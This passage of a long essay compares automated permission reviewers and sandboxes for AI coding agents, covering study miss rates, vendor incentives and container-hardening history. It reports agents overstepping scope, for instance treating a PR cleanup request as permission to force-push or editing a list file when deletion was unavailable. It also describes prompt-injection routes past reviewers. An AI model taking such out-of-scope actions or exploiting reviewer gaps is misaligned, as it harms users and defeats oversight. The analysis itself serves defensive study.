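| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch.

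Later tests by outside companies gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It caught about half of its earlier misses among the attacks Anthropic had not been shown, so the improvement went beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

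Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% in bypass mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Automated review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it cut the attack success rate from 19% to 6%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

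Automated review did much worse when researchers deliberately made the user's request ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as canceling old jobs or deleting stale files, with forbidden targets placed close to permitted ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Many of these were edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer doesn't check. For example, when the usual command for deleting an item was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the items. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

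*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this failure. The study ran three newer products on the same 128 tasks and counted the out-of-scope actions that each product's reviewer approved. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54%, Codex's 93%, and Qwen Code's 80%. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, however, neither the user's request nor any tool output contained the rule that made the action wrong. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

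Adding a sentence that stated whose items the agent could change, and where, reduced the reviewers' miss rates to between 8% and 26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Switching to a stronger reviewing model had not helped Codex or Qwen Code. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

Stating a limit clearly in the request can therefore help more than improving the reviewer, but developers have to think of the limit and write it down, which is one of the tasks automated review was supposed to spare them. A local sandbox has explicit limits, but it would help little with these tasks in practice because shared jobs and storage usually sit on remote systems that the agent needs to reach, as in the Kiro outage.

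### Enforced limits against a model's judgment

When auto mode appeared in March 2026, the developer and writer Simon Willison was unconvinced by its automated review, because the review depends on a model, which may not give the same answer every time. He wanted a sandbox on by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. Auto mode's default rules allowed the agent to install packages that a project already listed, and attackers had compromised one such package, LiteLLM, on the day auto mode appeared.

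After the study of 1,053 testers, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts. But auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison wanted more independent evidence about prompt injection. In one possible attack, a package's instructions would tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that actually steals data. Each command would look like a normal part of the job. An outside tester later got malicious code past auto mode, and Willison agreed with the tester that only a sandbox is safe when someone may try to attack the agent.

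Willison also understands why developers dislike restrictions. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, he says he gets "enormous value" from agents with as few limits as possible, but worries about what could go wrong.

Anthropic justifies automated review by pointing to the effort a sandbox requires. It calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. It designed auto mode to replace bypass mode, which requires no maintenance and provides no protection. Auto mode misses 17% of overreaching actions, which is still a large improvement over bypass mode. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every command, but the later study suggests that few people read that carefully for long.

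The complaint about sandbox maintenance is fair but somewhat overstated. Users do report trouble with ports, logins and caches, but Cursor's sandbox lets package installations reach approved registries without breaking the isolation. Automated review needs maintenance too. By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and the project's own remote repositories, so a company must list its other repositories, storage and domains to stop the reviewer from blocking routine work. Anthropic's documentation also records additions to the list of actions to block in at least seven releases, including reverse shells and links that carry private data in their addresses. A sandbox rule against writing outside the project doesn't need a new entry for each new way of doing so.

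Users can set limits for the reviewer in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to push code. The reviewer then blocks pushes, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the limit can disappear. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness enforces without a model.

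Anthropic mostly agrees with Willison on the principle. It acknowledges that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and says its engineers have put the most effort into access boundaries. Its documentation describes auto mode's reviewer as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". The remaining dispute is over whether the stronger protection is worth imposing on users who haven't asked for it, and comparing auto mode with human reviewers can't settle that.

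### How a convenient substitute weakens demand for a sandbox

The sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% for Anthropic's staff, a benefit users could notice at once. Auto mode offers the same benefit without any setup, so the harm the sandbox might prevent is now almost the only reason for a developer to put up with the failed tests and missing logins it causes.

Automated review also reduces that harm. In the earlier example, the sandbox was worth an expected $120 a year to the developer. If automated review prevented half of every kind of harm, the sandbox would be worth only $60. In practice its value would probably fall by less, because a sandbox with file and network limits can prevent some of the harm that review misses, such as theft by a hidden installation script.

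Claude Code's design makes auto mode easier to choose than the sandbox. Its prompts for shell commands can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so users see the alternative just when the prompts have become annoying. Turning on the sandbox takes a separate command. The documentation requires isolation for unattended runs in bypass mode, but lists "None" as the isolation needed for auto mode, with a sandbox as an extra layer. Someone who moves from bypass mode to auto mode can reasonably conclude that they no longer need a container.

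It is unknown whether auto mode has reduced sandbox use. Prasakis's survey measured adoption only once, in 2026, with no earlier figure for comparison. Most people in that survey who had never used a sandbox had never considered one, so for them auto mode probably replaced prompts or bypass mode, a change that makes them safer. Gusto, a payroll company and one of the customers in Anthropic's announcement, adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks altogether.

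Developers who would otherwise have set up a sandbox lose the most. If users no longer complain about prompts, vendors also have less reason to fix the port forwarding and login problems that keep sandboxes unpopular. Users are left with fewer options, too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between repeated approval and automated review they couldn't inspect.

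### Using a sandbox and automated review together

Automated review can work alongside a sandbox rather than replace it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex, automated review doesn't change the sandbox's file and network limits, only who answers requests to go beyond them.

Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how the sandbox and the reviewer divide the work. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

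This reviewer can still make mistakes. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code or send data out. Testers also found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. But when the reviewer wrongly approves a request, the sandbox still confines the commands that didn't need an exception, whereas Claude Code with the sandbox off has no second barrier.

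OpenAI's settings for its own employees are stricter. They require Codex to stay in the sandbox, and they turn on automated review. A company-wide network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, so employees can't simply remove the boundary when it becomes inconvenient.

Claude Code users can also combine the two by turning on the sandbox in auto mode. When a command needs network access, Claude lists the hosts required, and the reviewer evaluates them along with the command. This makes the sandbox less disruptive because the developer doesn't have to approve every new address by hand. But it also leaves a model to decide when to open the network, so a company worried about theft would still want to block some addresses outright.

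A sandbox can also give the reviewer better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in a sandbox, then shows the reviewer a short report of what changed. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the request exactly, but the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. The report showed that change, so the reviewer blocked the command, and the agent copied the files itself. In another test, a database update also deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

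The trial run added about half a second to each command the reviewer allowed and 1.5 seconds to each one it blocked. It also raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019. When a command affects only the developer's machine, this overhead is small compared with the benefit of showing the reviewer what the command does. Commands that act on a remote service are harder to try out, because the trial itself could delete the live database.

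## How competition shapes the defaults that vendors choose

A sandbox that is on by default annoys some users immediately, while the users it protects may never know they avoided a loss. If annoyed developers can easily switch to a rival agent, the vendor has a commercial reason to leave the sandbox off and rely on prompts or automated review. Economists described this pressure in other software markets before coding agents existed. But competition explains only part of the gap between available and adopted hardening, because Codex, Cursor and Zed isolate by default while competing for many of the same developers as Claude Code.

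### What a developer can judge in a trial

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market in which only the sellers know their quality. In its example, used-car owners know whether their car is reliable or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at one price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on offer and then the price.

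In Akerlof's numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much. At a price of p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

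*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that software buyers won't pay extra for security because they can't check vendors' claims about it, so vendors have little reason to spend money on it. The paper adds that in many cases the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either.

A developer who tries a coding agent for an afternoon can see how quickly it finishes a task, how often it stops and whether it works with the project's database, but learns almost nothing about isolation. The agent completes the same tasks without a sandbox, often with fewer failures, and the developer has no reason to wonder what an installation script could have read. Even someone who has turned the sandbox on may not know whether it is running. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Anthropic provides test commands for checking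 that the isolation works.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect, because anyone can look up whether a product's sandbox is on by default. But developers don't know how much that setting is worth to them, because no vendor publishes how often its users come to harm. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user complained that the sandbox had no "clear value proposition" and got in the way of cloud tools and integration tests, and asked Cursor to explain it properly or remove it. Cursor replied that the sandbox limits what the agent's shell commands can physically do, which is accurate but doesn't help a developer weigh the failed tests against the harm avoided.

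Akerlof also pointed out that when buyers judge by the average, sellers as a group get most of the reward for good quality. Similarly, if one vendor's safe default prevents a disaster that would have been widely reported, developers may keep their confidence in coding agents generally, including those that ship without a sandbox.

### Early release, compatibility and other people's losses

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that poor security often results from incentives rather than a lack of technical skill. Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, cost much more to develop than to copy, and are hard to leave once a customer has invested in them. These features favor a few dominant firms, so a vendor gains a great deal by reaching the market early. Anderson thought the attitude in a saying about Microsoft, "we'll ship it on Tuesday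 and get it right by version 3", was perfectly rational in such a market, though critics attributed it to Bill Gates's character.

A platform also needs other companies to write software for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. In Anderson's view, compulsory security would have made Windows less valuable by burdening application developers. Anderson and Moore write that platform vendors typically neglect security while building their market position, then add too much later to lock customers in.

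Coding agents depend on compatibility at least as much, because they have to work with compilers, package managers, cloud tools and MCP servers that other people wrote. A developer whose build fails inside the sandbox is likely to blame the agent. Wiesen describes OpenAI's work on Windows as balancing compatibility with real enforcement, and Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it moved Cowork's MCP servers to the host.

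The argument about dominant firms fits AI coding tools less well. A developer can install a second agent beside the first and use both on the same project, so leaving is easier than it was for a Windows customer. This weakens the case for doing whatever it takes to capture the market. It also makes each irritating default riskier for the vendor, because users can leave the same day.

Early release can still benefit customers. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that can patch its software after selling it. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it, so the vendor gains by releasing a buggier product early and fixing it once the market has grown. When two firms compete, the one that offers customers more value releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but spends more on patching. Its customers get the product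 sooner and better support afterward.

That reasoning is weaker when the damage is permanent. A patch can fix the flaw that let an agent delete a home folder, but it can't restore the files or undo the theft of a key. Vendors also wouldn't ordinarily patch a sandbox that is off by default, because it isn't a bug, and turning it on later would change how the product works for people who have already built their routines around it.

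Anderson's other explanation is about who bears the losses when security fails. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and had widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud. Coding agent vendors are mostly in the position of the European banks, because users, their employers and their customers bore most of the losses in the incidents described earlier. AWS was an exception when Kiro took down AWS's own service.

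### How frequent releases make restrictions break

Cursor released version 3.6 on 29 May 2026 and version 3.23 on 1 October, which is about one release a week if it used every number in between. Claude Code was at version 2.1.205 on 17 July and had passed 2.1.283 by December. Each new feature may need a file or network address that the sandbox blocks, which is one reason Anthropic calls sandboxes high-maintenance.

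Cursor faced complaints soon after introducing its sandbox in October 2025. The forum thread *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying* describes commands that failed inside the sandbox in a version from mid-November. Cursor acknowledged that the agent did not always retry such commands with full permissions after the user had agreed, and that this was especially frustrating for Git operations such as `git push`. It also mentioned a known bug that made sandbox mode ignore users' command allowlists for Git.

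Frequent releases also let a vendor fix such problems within days, but a sandbox needs more careful testing than most features. Zed explains that developers can often dismiss an ordinary bug as too rare to matter, whereas an attacker can create the rare conditions that trigger a sandbox bug.

In Zed's example, an agent with write access to a folder asks for access to a subfolder. The user sees a harmless path and approves. In the few hundred microseconds before the sandbox starts, a second process replaces the subfolder with a link to the user's home folder. A sandbox that didn't check for this switch would let the agent write an attacker's login key into the home folder. Zed's sandbox detects the switch and blocks the command.

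A customer comparing two agents could not tell which one made this security check. The vendor that builds it delays other features that customers would see.

### A game between two vendors

A simple game with invented numbers shows when this pressure decides the outcome. Two vendors sell similar agents, and each either isolates by default or skips isolation. If both isolate, each earns 10. If only one skips isolation, it takes 3 from the other because its agent fails or interrupts less often, but it bears a cost k from incidents, such as repairs, refunds and lost reputation. If both skip, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 10 − k.

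| Vendor A | Vendor B | Payoffs to A and B | If k = 1 | If k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates | Isolates | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Skips | Isolates | 13 − k and 7 | 12 and 7 | 9 and 7 |
| Isolates | Skips | 7 and 13 − k | 7 and 12 | 7 and 9 |
| Skips | Skips | 10 − k and 10 − k | 9 and 9 | 6 and 6 |

If B isolates, A earns 10 by isolating and 13 − k by skipping. If B skips, A earns 7 by isolating and 10 − k by skipping. In both cases, skipping changes A's payoff by 3 − k, so A does better by skipping when k is below 3 and by isolating when k is above 3. When k is exactly 3, A earns the same either way.

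When k is 1, both vendors skip isolation and earn 9 each, although each would earn 10 if both isolated. A vendor that isolates alone earns only 7, so neither gains by changing its own default. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When k is 4, both isolate, because a vendor that skipped isolation would win customers but earn 9 instead of 10.

The vendor's better choice depends on whether k exceeds the 3 it gains by skipping the sandbox, regardless of the starting payoff of 10. That gain rests on the assumption that users prefer an agent without a sandbox. If a sandbox attracts users because it means fewer prompts, skipping it loses customers, and isolating is the better choice even when incidents cost the vendor nothing.

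The cost k includes only the vendor's own losses. If incidents cost the vendor 1 and its customers 50, the vendor still skips hardening unless the law or a large customer makes it bear more of the loss.

The two vendors may face different incident costs. Since neither one's best choice depends on the other's, each can compare its own k with 3. If k is 1 for A and 4 for B, A skips isolation and earns 12, while B isolates and earns 7. B would earn only 6 if it skipped. A market can therefore end up with mixed defaults even when every vendor makes its best choice.

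The game allows only one choice, but vendors can also revise their defaults over time. Suppose k is 1 and each vendor isolates until the other skips isolation, then skips it permanently. The first to skip gains 2 in that period and loses 1 in every later one. If a vendor values each period at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses total d/(1 − d) in present value. Both vendors keep isolating if this total is at least 2, which requires d to be at least two-thirds. A company that expects a rival to overtake it within months may not value the future that highly.

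The game also omits automated review, which can lead a vendor to skip isolation. Suppose k is 4, so that both vendors would isolate, and one vendor then develops a reviewing model that halves its incident costs. Its k falls to 2, and skipping isolation becomes the better choice. Its users are safer than they would be with neither protection, but they may be less safe than they would have been with a sandbox.

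### Evidence that fewer interruptions win users

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode, which lets its agent work with fewer interruptions, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If customers believe that figure, a vendor whose agent keeps stopping is at a serious disadvantage.

Auto mode was optional for these customers at the time, so users or their employers had chosen it. Developers who give agents long tasks have the most to gain from auto mode and probably produce more pull requests anyway. Suppose these developers ship six a week and others ship four, whichever mode they use. If they make up 75% of auto mode users and 20% of everyone else, auto mode users average 5.5 pull requests a week and everyone else averages 4.4. Auto mode users would then ship 25% more even though the mode had no effect on their output.

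The number of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. Because Anthropic compared ways of granting permission, the figure is evidence that people value fewer interruptions, not that they value the absence of a sandbox. A sandbox can also reduce interruptions.

The 14 August change of default allows a fairer test. Team users who had never set a preference moved to auto mode without choosing it, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how each group's output changed over the following weeks would control for any lasting differences between the groups.

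Customer stories have a similar weakness. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies where reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, but Anthropic selected and published these accounts. One company, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so its users were not self-selected, but Anthropic gives no separate output figure for the company.

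OpenAI's evidence is more telling because it includes criticism of Codex's own default. Trębacz and colleagues write that the sandbox's limits "frustrate users", often make long background sessions impossible and carry "large productivity costs". Some users respond by switching to Full Access mode. With automated review, sessions stop to wait for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues were introducing automated review as the solution, so they had some reason to stress the problem. Still, it soon accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

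Anthropic's explanations are similar. In March 2026 it described its original approval prompts as "purposefully conservative" but noted that the prompts prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. It has also written that as agents become more capable, what users lose by not using them increasingly outweighs the risk, provided the products can be made safe. In these explanations the companies cite frustrated users and lost productivity rather than rivals. A company would be unlikely to disclose that it had weakened a default to keep up with a competitor, so their silence is weak evidence for or against competitive pressure.

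### Why some vendors isolate in the same market

If every vendor faced the same gain and the same incident costs, they would all choose the same default in this game. Codex, Cursor and Zed chose differently from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, so the vendors must differ in some way that affects their choice. Four differences could explain why their defaults vary.

One possible explanation for the different defaults is the design each product started with. Wiesen writes that every Codex command is "sandboxed from the start", whereas Claude Code began with approval prompts. Adding restrictions to an existing product disrupts users' routines, a problem that a new product avoids by including them from the start. But Cursor and Zed both added sandboxes to existing products and then turned them on. Cursor and Anthropic released their sandboxes in the same month, October 2025, using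 the same macOS feature. Anthropic has since changed a default for existing users too, by moving them to auto mode.

Operating-system support explains vendors' choices on Windows, where OpenAI had to build its own sandbox, better than it explains why some vendors turn sandboxing on by default and others don't. Claude Code's sandbox already works on macOS and Linux, so Anthropic could have turned it on by default there and left it off on native Windows, as Cursor and Zed in effect do. Uneven support also helps explain why Claude Code continues without its sandbox when the sandbox fails to start, because refusing to run would have made the product unusable on some machines.

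Anthropic emphasizes that developers can judge commands and office workers often can't. This difference explains why it isolated Cowork and not Claude Code, but not why OpenAI, Cursor and Zed chose isolation for developers who read commands as well as Claude Code's users do.

The most convincing explanation for why some vendors isolate by default comes from the vendors themselves, who presented the sandbox as a convenience. Cursor promised that its sandbox would maintain the existing level of security with fewer interactions for the user. It considered writing finer rules about which commands to allow, but decided that a sandbox would let the agent run more of them automatically. Zed says users either approve each action, which is tedious, or let the agent do anything, which is dangerous, and offers the sandbox as a way to avoid both. Wiesen likewise wanted to spare Windows users from approving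 nearly every command. In terms of the game, these companies expected isolation to lose them few customers and perhaps win some.

Anthropic could also have made its sandbox the default, since the sandbox had sharply reduced approval prompts for its own staff. It chose auto mode, which removes prompts without blocking the tools that developers rely on. Automated review alone doesn't explain this choice, because Codex and Cursor combine it with a sandbox. Anthropic may have judged that its users would tolerate fewer failed commands, or that auto mode made the remaining risk acceptable. The companies' published reasons don't establish which explanation is right.

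Cursor has also been willing to annoy some users for the sake of safety. In the thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user who preferred an allowlist objected that the product kept steering people toward Auto-review. Cursor replied that Auto-review is safer for most people who use an allowlist, because they click "Run" on every command without considering the consequences, and that anyone can turn the suggestion off.

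Competition seems to influence how strict a sandbox is more than whether a product has one. All three coding agents that run in a sandbox by default leave credential files readable, and Cursor has loosened its network rules since the first version. These vendors kept the restrictions that users seldom notice, such as the ban on writing outside the project. They relaxed the ones that would interrupt ordinary work, and preventing key theft depends largely on those.

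### When competition has improved security

Competition has made software vendors fix security flaws faster. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied flaws that affected several vendors at once. When one vendor releases a patch, it reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then target the other vendors' customers. The threat of this disclosure led vendors to release patches about 24 days sooner. Competition between vendors of similar products, whose customers could compare their responses and punish the slow ones, led to patches 52 days sooner on average. Vendors with larger sales also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for each additional 10% in sales.

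*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the study, again found that both direct rivals and vendors in other markets with the same flaw affected how long a vendor took to patch. Its data came from 2000 to 2003, when vendors released software far less often than coding agent companies do now.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached a less straightforward result. In Jo's model, vendors of a free product compete for users through security alone. Each of n vendors chooses a level of security

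s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ reflects the cost of improving security. A monopolist chooses zero, because it has no users to win. If nobody is loyal and a/φ equals 1, each of two vendors chooses 0.50, each of three chooses 0.47 and each of four chooses 0.43. Some competition is essential, but each additional rival reduces what a vendor can gain from further investment. Loyal users reduce it too, since they stay whatever the vendor does.

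Jo examined 586 web browser flaws patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when fewer companies shared the market, but a vendor that was too dominant lost some of that advantage. Jo measured concentration within one market, whereas Arora and colleagues counted the vendors that shared a flaw, so both findings can be right. Neither study suggests that a vendor with no rivals would be safest.

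Jo's model assumes that users can observe security and choose products by it, unlike Akerlof's buyers, who can't observe quality. Patching comes close to meeting Jo's assumption. Flaws are publicly described and patches are dated, so a customer can see that one vendor took a week and another took two months. A default sandbox has no comparable record, because nobody counts the thefts it prevented. Competition is therefore more likely to speed up the repair of a known sandbox flaw than to lead a vendor to turn its sandbox on by default.

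Vendors do compete on security when they have a number to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, in which its models in auto mode resisted prompt injection better than OpenAI's model in Codex. Anthropic had commissioned the test, but parts of its design were fair to OpenAI. Anthropic never saw the attack scenarios, and their designers had refined them against an older Claude model rather than an OpenAI one. However, the browser tools in the test ran through MCP, which Codex's sandbox doesn't cover, so the results reflected little of the protection Codex provides by isolating shell commands by default. The results were also out of date when published, because OpenAI had already updated its reviewer.

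Anderson warned that vendors who pay for their own evaluations have a reason to look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating secure computers, the government evaluated the products it would rely on. A later European scheme made vendors pay for evaluations, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Nothing suggests that Trajectory Labs went easy on Anthropic, but a vendor that commissions a test can still decide what the test measures.

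Publishing the code for a protection lets outsiders examine it without the vendor's help. Anthropic released the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that others could audit the boundary, and OpenAI did the same with its automated reviewer. Few developers will read either, but a researcher who does can publish a comparison that customers understand. An independent test could install each agent with its default settings, run the same malicious package and report which files the package stole. Vendors would then be able to compete on the published results, though under current defaults even the products that isolate might score poorly.

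## Container security, where strong settings stayed optional for years

Makers of container software have faced a similar choice of defaults for ten years. In February 2016 Docker turned on a seccomp filter, which blocks risky system calls, for all its users. The same release added user namespaces, which protect better against some attacks, but left them off by default, as they still are in 2026. The two settings fared differently mostly because of how much existing software each one broke. Competition doesn't explain the difference, since one company released both on the same day.

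### What each setting stops

By default, a program in a container runs as root, the Linux administrator account, and the host's kernel also treats it as root. An attacker who breaks out of the container then has root access to the host (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a group of servers, called a cluster.

The simplest remedy is to run the program as an ordinary user. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* recommends this as the best way to stop an attacker inside a container from gaining extra privileges. The person who builds the container image, the package of files a container starts from, normally chooses the user. LearnKube's *From Linux Primitives to Kubernetes Security Contexts* (2025) notes that containers typically start as root because Kubernetes, like Docker, accepts whatever the image specifies. The server's owner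 therefore bears the risk of the image builder's choice.

User namespaces help with programs written to run as root. The program is root inside the container, but the kernel maps it to an unprivileged account on the host. In Docker's example, user 0 in the container is user 231072 on the host, an ID that belongs to no real user.

Docker's background program, the daemon, still runs as root when user namespaces are on. In rootless mode the daemon, too, runs as an ordinary user, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the container software gets only that user's access. The seccomp filter instead blocks certain requests from a container, such as requests to load code into the kernel or reboot the host.

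| Setting | Docker | Kubernetes | Default in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | On since February 2016 | Switched off in 2016; a setting to restore it on each server became stable in April 2023 | On in Docker, off in Kubernetes |
| User namespaces | Optional since February 2016 | First version in 2022, stable in April 2026 | Off in both |
| Rootless operation | Experimental in 2019, stable in December 2020 | First version in 2021, beta in September 2026 | Off in both |
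| Non-root user | The image decides | The image decides, unless the operator overrides it | Usually root |

### Why Docker could turn on the filter for everyone

Docker's filter broke very little. Jess Frazelle, who worked on it, recalled in a discussion of a similar proposal, Kubernetes' *seccomp* (2017), that its release broke nothing for anyone. Frazelle was surprised, even after testing every public Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image) and all the official images.

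The list of blocked calls helps explain this. Nearly two-thirds of the entries in Docker's current table also require a special privilege that Docker withholds from containers by default, and several others are obsolete. For most programs, the filter mostly duplicated existing restrictions. It matters more when those restrictions fail, or for the few calls that had no other restriction.

Docker also chose what to block with compatibility in mind. Frazelle gave the example that Docker did not block the operation behind Dirty COW, a serious Linux flaw, because doing so would have broken every program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. In Frazelle's view, if a change to the filter breaks a program, the filter is at fault. Docker's documentation accordingly calls the filter only "moderately protective".

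A vendor can still strengthen a moderate filter that everyone already has. Docker has since blocked io_uring, a fast way of reading and writing data, because attackers could use flaws in it to escape from containers. It has also blocked containers from accessing the kernel's cryptographic functions in response to CVE-2026-31431. Users who update Docker get these protections even if they don't know the filter exists.

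Enabling user namespaces by default would have caused immediate problems for existing Docker users. An image records an owner for each of its files, and containers on one machine share those files to save space. Docker's *Experimental* (2017), which describes the feature before its stable release, explains that Docker therefore used a single mapping for all containers and changed the files' owners when it downloaded an image. A user's existing images were stored under the old owners. Turning on the feature hides those images and any existing containers, so a user who upgraded to a version with it on might have thought Docker had deleted them.

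| What the setting affects | Seccomp filter | User namespaces |
|---|---|---|
| Existing images | Frazelle's tests found no breakage | Hidden while the feature is on |
| Storage | File ownership unchanged | Folders shared from the host may need new owners, and some storage drivers fail |
| Networking | Ordinary connections unaffected | Containers cannot share the host's network directly |
| Exempting one container | One option removes the filter | One option removes the mapping, but changed file owners can still break tools such as `sudo` |

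Docker's users had to find and configure user namespaces themselves. When raesene upgraded an Ubuntu machine on release, the namespaces appeared to be off, so *Docker User Namespaces* (raesene, 2016) gave instructions for turning them on, starting with copying a system configuration file. Five days after the release, TechCentral.ie's *Docker responds to criticism with rootless run time* (2016) reported that Docker had addressed one of the longest-standing criticisms of it. Docker now had the feature, but anyone who upgraded without changing the configuration still had containers whose root user was root on the host.

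### How Kubernetes lost the filter that Docker had added

Kubernetes used Docker to start its containers in 2016, so Docker's new filter would have applied to them as well. But Kubernetes 1.2 had no way to control the filter for individual workloads. Kubernetes' *KEP-135* (2019), a later proposal to tidy up the feature, says the project switched the filter off "to prevent a regression", meaning to keep an upgrade from breaking programs that had worked before. The filter could then apply to an image on a developer's laptop but not to the same image on the company's servers.

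The next version, 1.3, let users choose a filter for each workload. This removed the original difficulty, because users could now exempt any program that broke, but the project did not change the default. In 2017, Frazelle proposed restoring a default filter. One reviewer replied that "changing defaults is hard" and that upgrading a server shouldn't automatically replace its filter. Another expected the filter to be a change for nearly every user, because few were likely to have one already. Reviewers raised design questions, Frazelle could not find the time to finish, and the proposal lapsed. KEP-135 reports that several such attempts were abandoned "due to friction and lack of investment".

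KEP-135 left the default out of its scope so that disagreement over it wouldn't delay the rest. So when Kubernetes declared seccomp support stable in version 1.19, workloads still ran without a filter unless someone asked for one. Kubernetes' *Enable seccomp for all workloads with a new v1.22 alpha feature* (2021) said that the move to stable had made no difference to overall security. It called the old default sensible for upgrades but said the project should fix it in the long term.

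The 2021 feature, SeccompDefault, is off by default. To turn it on, an administrator has to start the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each server, with the option `--seccomp-default`. New or restarted workloads on that server then get the standard filter unless their own settings override it. Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021) advises testing every application first, checking the logs for blocked system calls, and enabling the option one server at a time. If an application fails, the administrator can exempt it or write a filter for it.

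The Kubernetes option to apply a seccomp filter by default became stable in version 1.27, in April 2023. In the discussion thread *Kubelet option to enable seccomp by default*, a developer asked whether the project was considering making the filter "literally" the default. The answer was no, because upgrades could break existing workloads without warning. Administrators must still turn on the option on each server, according to *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, the documentation for version 1.36 from April 2026.

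The project's caution is understandable, because a stopped payment service costs its owner money within minutes, while a missing filter may never matter. Frazelle's test also covered only public images, and companies run private software on Kubernetes that nobody outside could test. But Docker accepted a similar risk and let anyone affected opt out. Kubernetes has had a similar opt-out since version 1.3, and every year without a default filter, users have added more workloads that nobody has tried with one.

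The project also lacks the data to settle the question. KEP-135 included no plan to measure how many workloads use a filter, and operators have to inspect their workloads' settings to find out. Other evidence is indirect. Datadog Security Labs' *What's new for security in Kubernetes 1.27* (2023) describes restoring the filter for each container as laborious. A Center for Internet Security checklist, reproduced in Tenable's *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true*, includes a step for administrators to change the default, which suggests that its compilers don't expect the filter to be on. Even Daytona, which sells isolation, ran its containers without the filter in the sandbox test described earlier.

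### User namespaces and rootless operation in 2026

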